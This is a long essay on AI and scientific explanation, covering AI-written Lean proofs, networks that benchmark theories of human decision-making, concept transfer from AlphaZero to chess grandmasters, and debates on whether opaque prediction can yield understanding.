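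Many of the new proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. People or AI systems write the definitions and every step of the argument as code, and Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones. People still have to check that the code states the right theorem, but they can then be sure the theorem is true without reading the proof. Yang-Hui He reports that in September Claude finished a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, using about 14 million lines. Mathematicians had understood a proof of that theorem since the 1990s, so they had little need to read the Lean version. With a new theorem, the Lean version may be available before anyone understands the argument.

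In August OpenAI released solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on their main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) notes that the solutions came with Lean versions and a document in which the model "reconstructs how the proof came together". That document is a post-hoc explanation, so it may be wrong about how the model found the proofs, even though the proofs are correct. It could still help a reader understand them. One of the ten problems concerned games in which players share quantum particles. Henry Yuen, who had spent a couple of years on it as a student, describes "a complicated mix of feelings" in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026).

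The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, lists another of the ten, which concerns the Closest Vector Problem, the task of finding the point of a regular grid nearest to a given point. The new result shows that in high dimensions this is hard for a computer even if it may settle for a grid point many times further away than the nearest one. Computer scientists can use the result without following the proof, since it gives them a reason to stop looking for a fast method. But anyone who wants to prove something similar about another problem needs to know why the argument works.

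Mathematicians have also kept working on results that AI already settled. Kevin Buzzard and his team have been writing their own Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024. According to Yang-Hui He, Buzzard points out that Claude took a somewhat different route from theirs, so there is still work to do. Yang-Hui He also reports that Will Sawin, who had worked on murmurations, found a better proof of the unit distance result after OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture. The first proof would have been enough if Sawin had only wanted to know whether the conjecture was true.

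## Human choice and chess: theories and lessons taken from models

Psychologists can't prove a theory of human choice the way mathematicians prove a theorem, and their data are noisy. Different people answer the same question differently, and one person's answer may change from day to day, so even a perfect theory would often predict the wrong choice. If a theory predicts 76% of choices correctly, psychologists need to know whether the other 24% are unpredictable or the theory has missed something.

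An opaque network can help show how complete a theory of human choice is. With enough training data, the network learns most of the regularities in people's choices, including those nobody has thought of. If it predicts better than the theory, the gap shows how much the theory misses. If it doesn't, the theory probably captures most of what is predictable. Either conclusion is provisional, because a better network might predict more accurately.

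### Correcting a theory with a network

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, tried this on 15 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which participants decided which of two groups of pedestrians a self-driving car should kill.

Their starting theory gave each kind of character, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog, a fixed value. It added up the values on each side, then subtracted a penalty if saving that side meant swerving or if its pedestrians were crossing illegally. If the totals are L and R, then

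chance of saving the left side = e^L / (e^L + e^R)

A side whose total is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being saved. The theory has 22 parameters, few enough for a person to read one by one, while the team's network has more than 3,000.

Researchers usually improve a theory by studying the cases where it is furthest from the data. But on average

(theory − data)² = (theory − truth)² + noise

and in a very large dataset the biggest gaps tend to be mostly noise. In one dilemma, 649 participants chose between killing four people and killing a dog and three cats. The theory predicted that 11.5% would kill the people, but 99.4% apparently did. In 44 similar dilemmas the figure was between 11.3% and 25.5%, so the odd result was probably a fault in the data. The network, which had learned from all the dilemmas together, predicted 16.8%.

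Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked for the biggest gaps between the theory's predictions and the network's. Many involved a person crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal crossing legally on the other side. In one case the theory predicted that 70% of participants would choose to kill the person, the network predicted 27%, and 30% did. The theory's penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally had together outweighed the extra value it gave a person over an animal. The team added a rule that favours humans over animals in all circumstances, then repeated the process.

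| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Values of the characters only | 71.9% | 0.779 |
| Starting theory, with both penalties | 75.6% | 0.814 |
| After one round of corrections | 76.0% | 0.823 |
| After four rounds | 76.8% | 0.830 |
| Network | 76.8% | 0.833 |

The corrections raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, but that was all the improvement the network had shown to be possible. Some of the new rules recovered contrasts that the experiment's designers had built into the dilemmas, such as young versus old. Others were more surprising, and the team tested three of them in new experiments. When participants had to choose between saving a human and a dog, they saved the human 11–28% less often if the human was a criminal, and the difference was statistically significant in all 18 comparisons.

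The method needs a lot of data. With small samples the network predicted worse than the theory, so it would have been a poor guide to the theory's mistakes.

### From an unrestricted network to a readable theory

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, built the theories into the networks themselves. They collected people's choices between almost 10,000 pairs of gambles. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) gives an example of the format:

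- Option A offers a 50% chance of $2 and a 50% chance of nothing.
- Option B offers $1 for certain.

Both options pay $1 on average, so a theory based on average winnings can't explain why someone would prefer one of them. Peterson and colleagues trained a series of networks, each less restricted than the one before. Below, x is a payoff and p is its probability.

1. In expected utility theory, a gamble is worth the sum of u(x) × p, where u is how much a payoff matters to the person. If u is the square root, A is worth 0.5 × 1.41 = 0.71 and B is worth 1, so most people should choose B. The network could learn any curve for u but had to combine the numbers in this way.
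2. In prospect theory, people also distort probabilities, so a gamble is worth the sum of u(x) × π(p). The network learned both curves.
3. The next network could value a gamble by any formula, as long as it ignored the other gamble.
4. The last network could use everything about both gambles in any way.

Each step improved the predictions, and the last improved them most. How much people value a gamble must therefore depend on the alternatives. To find out how, the team looked for problems where the classic theories did much worse than the unrestricted network. Many had a dominated option, where every outcome of one gamble was worse than every outcome of the other. Others offered a choice between a likely loss and a very uncertain gamble.

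Peterson and colleagues then built a readable model with two payoff curves and two probability curves. One payoff curve weighs losses more heavily than gains, and the other treats them alike. The model blends the curves according to the problem and uses a fixed probability when one option is dominated. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted which option most people chose.

| Model | Correct predictions |
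|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned curve | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory, learned curves | 82.3% |
| Readable mixture of curves | 84.2% |
| Unrestricted network | 84.8% |

The mixture closed about three-quarters of the gap between prospect theory and the network. On squared error, which also reflects the size of the majority, it did slightly better than the network. After the team adjusted the mixture to individual participants, its average squared error was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory.

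The mixture is not fully interpretable, because two small neural networks set the blend of the curves. Peterson and colleagues identified the properties of a problem that best predict the blend, such as its largest and smallest payoffs, but they have no formula for the blend.

### Whose behaviour sets the ceiling

The ceiling also depends on who took part. Peterson's participants answered online. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) trained networks of the same design on these choices and on choices from laboratory experiments, then tested each network on both. The errors below are root mean squared errors, in percentage points of the share choosing an option.

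| Trained on | Error on laboratory choices | Error on online choices |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory choices | 7 | 17 |
| Online choices | 12 | 10 |

Each network predicted choices well on new problems of the kind it was trained on and less well on the other kind. The online participants' choices were closer to 50–50 than the laboratory participants', especially when one option was clearly better, which suggests that some of them were guessing. When Thomas and colleagues added to the laboratory network the assumption that some people online guess and the rest choose less consistently than people in the laboratory, its error on the online choices fell from 17 points to 12.

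The unrestricted network therefore probably learned, in part, how inattentive people are online. The fixed probability for dominated options in Peterson's readable model may also describe this inattention. A theory that matches a network can describe the conditions of an experiment as well as the way people weigh risks, much as a DNA model can learn the preferences of a laboratory enzyme.

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) studied strategic games, where the result also depends on another player's choices. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, they found that a neural network predicted more than 90,000 decisions more accurately than the leading theories did. Those theories therefore also leave some predictable patterns in people's choices unexplained.

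### Centaur and its critics

Centaur extends the approach to psychology as a whole. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built it from Llama, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They trained Llama further on written descriptions of 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices.

Each model's score was based on the probability it gave to what people actually chose. For participants it was not trained on, Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, while theories designed for each experiment gave it about 57%. Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments compared. It also did better when the spaceships in a familiar task were replaced with magic carpets, a story that was not in its training data.

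*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur provides no mechanism of thought and is on the way to a "unified model of behavior *sans* cognition". It also argues that the same approach would work on almost any data with statistical regularities, whether or not the data came from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that comparing only answers can't show whether a system thinks as people do.

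Binz and colleagues claim less in the published paper than some of this criticism implies. They present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory and a tool for developing one. They also offer two kinds of evidence that it resembles people. In one study, Centaur predicted people's answers with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's with 35%. Its activations also predicted human brain activity better after the extra training.

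Neither result rebuts the criticism. A model trained on human choices should predict humans best, and Centaur might have predicted the artificial player equally well if Binz and colleagues had trained it on that player's choices. The match with brain activity shows that Centaur and the brain contain related information, but they may process it differently. The criticism doesn't affect Centaur's use as a ceiling, though, because that requires only accurate predictions. Its lead over the specialised theories is good evidence that they miss something predictable in human choices.

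### Theories written as programs

Language models can also write the readable theory. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes two such systems. CogFunSearch has a language model repeatedly rewrite short programs and favours those that assign higher probability to people's recorded choices. This resembles symbolic regression, except that a language model proposes the changes and the result is a program. GeCCo gives a language model a description of the task and has it write a theory directly.

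If such a program predicted as well as the best network, psychologists could read it line by line and use it instead. They would still have to decide whether it describes how people think, because quite different programs can fit the same choices. Besides measuring fit, the 2026 paper therefore adds other checks that human modellers normally make.

A program is also easier to test than an explanation in words, because it has to produce a number before anyone knows what people chose. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* describes a language model that reasons in words before it predicts a choice. The psychological mechanisms it names include both "Risk-Seeking" and "Uncertainty Aversion", so someone can use them to explain any choice after the fact.

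### A chess concept as a direction

In chess, researchers have tried to pass a model's knowledge directly to people. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues nevertheless found many human chess concepts in the program's activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people lack.

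AlphaZero's network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses it to explore possible continuations. Schut and colleagues assumed that when AlphaZero chooses one continuation over another, some concept explains the choice. They represented a concept as a list of weights, v, one for each activation in a layer of the network. As in a linear probe, a position's score is the weighted sum of its activations. They used a computer to search for a v, with as many zeros as possible, that scores positions in the chosen continuation higher than those in the rejected ones.

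The real layer has 16,384 activations, but suppose it had three. At the two steps of the preferred continuation they are (2, 5, 1) and (3, 4, 2), and at the two steps of the rejected one they are (2, 1, 1) and (4, 2, 2). Only the second activation is higher in the preferred continuation at both steps, so v could be (0, 1, 0). The scores are 5 and 4 for the preferred continuation and 1 and 2 for the rejected one.

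Researchers call such a list a direction because they can steer a network by adding it to the activations, as Lu and colleagues did with protein-folding programs. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues did the same with concepts that chess players already had names for, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper. AlphaZero solved more puzzles on a concept when they added its direction, so these directions influence its moves.

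Most of the directions they found were not worth teaching, so they used two filters:

- To see whether a concept was teachable, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions illustrating it. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.
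- To see whether a concept was new, they compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with as many from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from the activations for AlphaZero's games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

About 17 of 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. The second filter shows only that AlphaZero's games represent a concept better than human games do. The concept could still be part of human chess, because grandmasters may know ideas that they rarely get to play.

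### Teaching four grandmasters

The 2023 version names the four players in its acknowledgements: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published scores are anonymous.

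| Player | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

In one of the puzzles, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop just to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreats it. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, so White can later give up the queen and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The player who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

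Overall, the players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. That standard error seems too small. Eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is then less than three standard errors above zero, so chance is still unlikely but much harder to dismiss.

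Even if the improvement is real, the lessons may not have taught these particular concepts. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's answers, a player might just learn to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that such experienced players already look for unusual ideas. The experiment had no control group, so it could not rule this out. Other grandmasters could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games and then taken the same final test, as the AI students did. If they had improved less, the concepts themselves would probably explain the difference.

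The study is good evidence that top players can learn something from AlphaZero's choices in an afternoon's worth of puzzles, and weaker evidence that they learned the concepts in its activations. Nobody can yet write down what they learned as an explanation. Schut and colleagues roughly describe one concept as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that such labels oversimplify. Another player couldn't find AlphaZero's moves from that description and would have to study the puzzles too.

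## Arguments that unexplained prediction will last or will pass

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves may have learned something that nobody can put into words. Much of scientific knowledge could become similarly hard to explain, or scientists could eventually explain what their models have learned. There are arguments for both outcomes that don't depend on any one field.

### Phenomena with no short description

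Some phenomena may be too complicated for any explanation that a person could follow. Suppose an outcome depends on 20 yes-or-no conditions, which have 2^20 combinations, or about a million. A rule for predicting the outcome must give a yes or no for each combination, so there are about 2^1,000,000 possible rules. A page of 3,000 characters, at 8 bits each, has at most 2^24,000 possible texts, so only a tiny fraction of the rules could fit on a page.

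A network can't learn a rule that has no pattern. If it trained on half of the possible combinations of inputs, it could only guess at the outputs for the rest. A model's success on new cases is therefore evidence that a pattern exists, but not that the pattern can be described briefly. The shortest accurate account of a storm's strength, for example, might run to thousands of pages.

A long explanation can be manageable if it comes in parts. Posner and colleagues cite the economist Herbert Simon, who observed that many complex systems consist of a few kinds of recurring parts that interact only weakly. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, similarly argue that complex things can be explained if people can build the explanation from simpler concepts. Assembling an aircraft takes great expertise, for example, but engineers can explain each step.

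Thompson's evolved chip shows that a working system needn't divide into neat parts, since some of its logic cells affected how it worked even though they weren't connected to anything. Natural selection is also a search that doesn't inherently favor tidy designs. Yet biologists keep finding reusable parts in living cells, such as the motifs in DNA, so complexity alone is a weak reason to expect biology to stay unexplained.

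### The end of theory

In 2008 Chris Anderson, then editor of the magazine Wired, argued in *The End of Theory* that scientists with enough data could rely on correlations and stop looking for causes. One of his examples was Google, which translated text without a theory of either language.

Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo replied in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* that any large enough database must contain meaningless correlations. A set of 1,000 unrelated quantities has 499,500 pairs, and about 5,000 of them would pass a 1% significance test by chance. Testing on new data removes most of these, but even a real correlation can stop holding. Google Flu Trends, which began a few months after Anderson's article, estimated flu cases from Google searches. In early 2013 its estimates of doctor visits for flu-like illness were about double the official figure.

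Juan Durán and Nico Formanek offer a more careful defence of unexplained models in a view they call computational reliabilism. As Buijsman and Durán describe it, a person is justified in believing a model's output if the model is reliable. Showing that it is reliable takes more than a high score, and the evidence can include checks on how the model was built, tests of whether its results hold under small changes, its past successes and failures, and expert judgement.

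Forecasters already treat weather models in much this way. But Buijsman and Durán acknowledge that the account doesn't specify how to combine these kinds of evidence, or in which cases a model counts as reliable. They describe a network that replaced part of a climate model and lost accuracy when the sea surface was more than 4 degrees warmer than in its training data. No track record from cooler conditions would have revealed the problem. The philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh argues that the network failed because it did not represent any of the physical processes involved.

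Failures under distribution shift are a strong practical reason to want mechanistic explanations, but engineers can often retrain the model instead, as ECMWF did when its rain forecasts went wrong. Retraining is harder for the climate of 2100, which nobody has observed, so the training data have to come from physics-based simulations. The demand for explanations should therefore last longest where data are missing and mistakes have serious consequences, though scientists may not find explanations even there.

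### Many accurate models of the same data

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described how many different models can predict the same outcome almost equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For example, researchers who want to predict an outcome from 5 of 30 available measurements can choose from 142,506 sets of five, and many of these may be almost equally accurate. Each set would point to different measurements as important, so a perfect explanation of one accurate model may give only one of several possible accounts of what matters.

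One response is to look for what the accurate models have in common. *Auditing Machine-Learning Models and Their Training Data with Explainability and First-Principles Verification* (2026) does this for models that predict spin Hall conductivity, a property of materials. It compares explanations across several models, then checks selected findings by calculating from the laws of physics. The check is necessary because all the models could have learned the same accident of the training data. The paper concludes that accuracy scores do not guarantee that a model's inputs track the physics or that its training data are correct.

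Comparing explanations also requires each one to describe its own model accurately. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested two popular attribution programs, SHAP and LIME, on groups of similarly accurate models. On a faithfulness scale where random attributions score about 0 and perfect ones score 1, SHAP and LIME scored 0.63 and 0.71 for models of Californian house prices, but only 0.29 and 0.31 for models of wine quality.

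The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin draws a more hopeful conclusion from the Rashomon effect. If many models are about equally accurate, some of them may be readable, so researchers should look for those before trying to explain an opaque one. Her best-known example, from 2019, concerns COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A readable alternative predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is:

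- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

This rule was about as accurate as COMPAS. But the case for readable models is strongest when the data consist of a few meaningful measurements, such as age, and much weaker for images or long stretches of DNA. In *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, prefer readable models where feasible but accept that nobody knows how to build a readable equivalent of many foundation models. A readable rule, like the one about the barometer, also still answers only the model question.

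### From an accurate model to a claim about the world

Suppose researchers have an extremely accurate model and a completely faithful explanation of it. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that the researchers still can't conclude that the world works as the explanation describes. They write the situation as a chain:

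f ← h* ← g*

Here f is the phenomenon, h* is the model that approximates it, and g* is the explanation that approximates the model. Researchers can test the model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happens, and the explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with what the model computes. But they want to know whether the phenomenon has the causes or mechanism that g* describes. Neither test uses the phenomenon's causes or mechanism as an input, so better results on both tests can't reveal them.

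A staircase lamp, for example, may have a switch on each floor, with two wires inside the wall connecting the switches. One wire completes the circuit when only the lower switch is up, and the other when only the upper switch is up. Model A checks each wire separately and predicts light if either completes the circuit. Model B counts the raised switches and predicts light if the number is odd.

| Switches up | Lamp | Model A: complete routes | Model B: raised switches |
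|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Off | 0 | 0 |
| Lower only | On | 1 | 1 |
| Upper only | On | 1 | 1 |
| Both | Off | 0 | 2 |

Both models are right every time, and researchers could describe either one faithfully, but only the description of model A matches the wiring. If someone cut one of the wires, a person who knew about the two routes, unlike one who had learned to count switches, could work out that the lamp would now light in only one position of the switches. Researchers with only model A would believe something true about the wall, but they would have the same evidence as researchers with only model B, who would believe something false. Someone would have to open the wall or cut a wire to find out which group was right.

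Oh and Jin also discuss networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The explanations correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The positive and negative images came from different sources, which used different markers. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. Testing at more hospitals exposes that kind of mistake, but it can't expose a clue that accompanies the disease at every available hospital. How patients are positioned might be such a clue. Researchers would then need a deliberate test, such as an image of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one.

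The argument is sound, but it also applies to theories written by people, which can predict perfectly and still be wrong about the mechanism. The argument also depends on what the tests include. If the lamp's data had contained cases with cut wires, model B would have failed some of them. A DNA model that correctly predicts the effects of edits to living cells has passed a much more informative test than one that predicts only natural sequences. Oh and Jin would answer that knowledge of which wire to cut, or which letters to edit, comes from outside the chain.

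They distinguish a strong reading of the chain, that it shows how a phenomenon actually works, from a weak one, that it suggests how the phenomenon might work. Only the weak reading is defensible, and even then the suggestion needs support from existing theory, from similar well-understood systems, or from an experiment. Goodfire's finding about DNA fragments and Alzheimer's is a suggestion of this kind.

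### Learning from a model without opening it

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to understanding is "link uncertainty" rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it represents. If that evidence has to come from outside the model, scientists may not need to explain the model itself.

Even a completely transparent model can fail to explain what happened in the real world. In the 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling used coins on a checkerboard to represent households of two types. A household moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own type, and the board ends up segregated. Anyone can follow each move, but the game shows only that segregation could arise this way, and doesn't establish that it did in any real city.

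Sullivan then compares three networks that are about equally opaque:

- One recognises skin cancer in photographs. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can help to explain why a patient needs a biopsy.
- Deep Patient predicts diseases from medical records. It partly tracks which tests doctors chose to order, so the link to the causes of disease is uncertain.
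- The third guesses people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Its developers took its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but it also picked up grooming and the conventions of profile pictures.

The networks are equally opaque, so opacity can't explain the difference in what people can learn from them. The comparison is persuasive on that point, but most of the understanding in the skin cancer case came from dermatology, not the network. Justin (2024), in *Deep Learning in Science*, reports a related objection from Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart, who doubt that such networks, like Schelling's model, show how something could happen. Deep Patient shows that medical records contain enough information to help predict schizophrenia, but it doesn't show how schizophrenia might arise.

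Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, relies on an older distinction between discovering an idea and justifying it. On this view, opacity is a problem when scientists present a network's output as a finding, but not when the network only points them to an idea that they then support in other ways, as mathematicians did when they proved the theorem about knots.

Duede's other example is a network that predicted where aftershocks would follow an earthquake. Its AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory, so the theory was missing something. When the researchers compared the network's predictions with maps of known physical quantities, three measures of stress in the rock accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Seismologists had not considered these measures relevant. A theory based on them can be tested without the network.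 In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo showed that a formula with two fitted parameters matched the network's accuracy, which supports Rudin's advice to try readable models first.

The comparison worked because seismologists already had names for those quantities. This approach would not work for Boge's second kind of opacity, which concerns what a network has learned rather than how it works. Justin uses the distinction to explain how a network differs from borrowed software. A programmer who imports someone else's function may not know how it works but can read what it does in the documentation, whereas people may know neither about a network.

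### Building mechanisms in or extracting them afterwards

Vinuesa and colleagues expect that scientists will be able to "learn from the learners". If a network predicts better than the best theory, it has presumably learned something the theory lacks, which scientists must then extract. In one of their examples, attribution identified the structures that mattered most in a turbulent flow. Engineers then rewarded a control program for acting on those structures, and the program controlled the flow very effectively.

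Mengaldo (2024), in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, proposes that researchers find out which data a successful model relied on and show the result to experts. If the experts would have relied on the same data, they have a reason to trust the model, and if not, they have a hypothesis to investigate. But Mengaldo assumes from the start that the model has learned causes, while admitting that it may have learned only spurious correlations. Oh and Jin argue that a record of accurate predictions and a faithful explanation of the model can't justify that assumption.

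Posner and colleagues would change the training instead. Their proposed "mechanistic world models" have three components. Variables describe the state of a system, mechanisms are rules with slots for certain types of variable, and a structure specifies which variables fill which slots. For example, a rule for attraction might have slots for two masses and a distance. The model could apply this rule to a star and a planet, then to the planet and its moon, without relearning it. Training would favour a small number of simple rules that work in many systems.

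So far this is a proposal, and Posner and colleagues accept that larger ordinary models might develop such mechanisms without help. The best evidence for their approach comes from planetary orbits, where a few general constraints led a network to encode forces instead of ellipses.

Oh and Jin object that if developers build a causal structure into a model, a later explanation only recovers what they put in and doesn't show how each step works in more detail. This objection is strong when developers build in the causes they expect to find. It is weaker against Posner and colleagues, who build in only a general preference for a few reusable rules, which the model then learns in training. That preference is still an assumption about the world, and it would mislead researchers wherever a phenomenon has no such rules.

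The two approaches also work together, as when Cranmer and colleagues restricted their network during training and then extracted a formula from it.

### Rewards for prediction and tests of explanations

Scientists get credit for a better prediction as soon as someone measures its accuracy, while an explanation may take years and turn out to be wrong. Mengaldo observes that scientists are often satisfied with a model's results and don't investigate how it reached them. If that continues, many models will stay unexplained even though someone could have explained them.

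The available figures are rough but mostly discouraging. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) reports a search of 1,151 scientific papers that mentioned interpretable machine learning. At least 56 of them (4.9%) used explanations of a model to form hypotheses about nature. Of those, 39 used SHAP, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP scores can't reliably show how a model responds to changes.

Researchers who develop explanation methods don't always test them either. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to record what 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences claimed. By this count, 77% proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test whether their explanations were faithful, and only 11% included a study with users. In a separate survey of 34 people who had used such methods, 44% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. About three-quarters still found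 explanations at least moderately helpful, although satisfied users may have been more likely to reply.

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports an even lower figure for user studies. Of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, 128, or 0.7%, were found to have tested explanations on people. The true share is probably higher, because the study examined only papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned such tests. Testing an explanation on people also differs from testing its faithfulness, because people can easily understand an explanation that is wrong about the model.

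Rewards can change, however. Aviation regulators already ask for explanations, and drug developers gain from knowing which part of a molecule matters. Unexplained prediction is most likely to last in fields where a good score is enough to get a model published or used.

### Theories and AI systems that could speed up explanation

*Mechanist* (2026) warns that researchers still study the mechanisms inside AI models mostly by hand, while the development of new models is getting faster and more automated. Even if researchers could eventually explain every model, developers might replace each one before the explanation was ready.

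An explanation that covers many models would help. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a general theory of how networks learn is emerging. They think the obstacle is complexity, not opacity, because researchers can freely measure networks and experiment on them. They also find that different networks often behave alike, and that simple laws describe some of their overall properties, such as how performance improves with size. But the theory they expect deals mainly with such broad properties, so it might explain why training works so well without identifying the patterns that WeatherNext Cyclones uses to judge a storm's strength.

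The other hope is that AI systems will do the explaining. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, using 84 small networks built to follow known programs, so the correct explanations were known. For each part of a network, an AI agent examined the activations, proposed what the part did, and altered the part to test the idea. If the test failed, the agent tried again.

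The best agent sorted 79% of the parts into the correct one of five categories, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common category. Another agent correctly described the overall task of 83% of the networks. The agents' first guesses were usually reasonable, and most failures came later, from incomplete tests or faulty code. In a real language model with 8 billion parameters, one agent correctly explained 8 of the 10 parts involved in adding three numbers. But the researchers had told the agents which parts to examine, and finding those parts is a large share of the work.

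It is also hard to tell whether an agent has explained a real model well. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's explanations with six published analyses, and the agent seemed competitive with the experts. But there were signs that the language model behind it had memorised at least one of the analyses. Some of the experts' answers were also doubtful. The experts had described one part of a network as attending to the previous word, but across 150 new examples it attended most to that word only 42% of the time.

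Human experts still outperform AI agents on harder tasks. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tested agents on research with sparse autoencoders, the best agent scored about 66 and a human expert 86. On the part of the test about steering a model, the best agent scored 31 and the expert 58. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that some tools for reading a model's activations gave agents no clear advantage over studying its behaviour from outside. Agents are improving quickly, so these scores are a poor guide to what they will be able to do in a few years.

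Explaining the world is a further step. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) describes a test in which agents analysed real data from 14 scientific fields and proposed mechanisms to account for them. Their proposals fell well short of the mechanisms in published papers. Those papers may contain mistakes, so the test could mark down a correct proposal.
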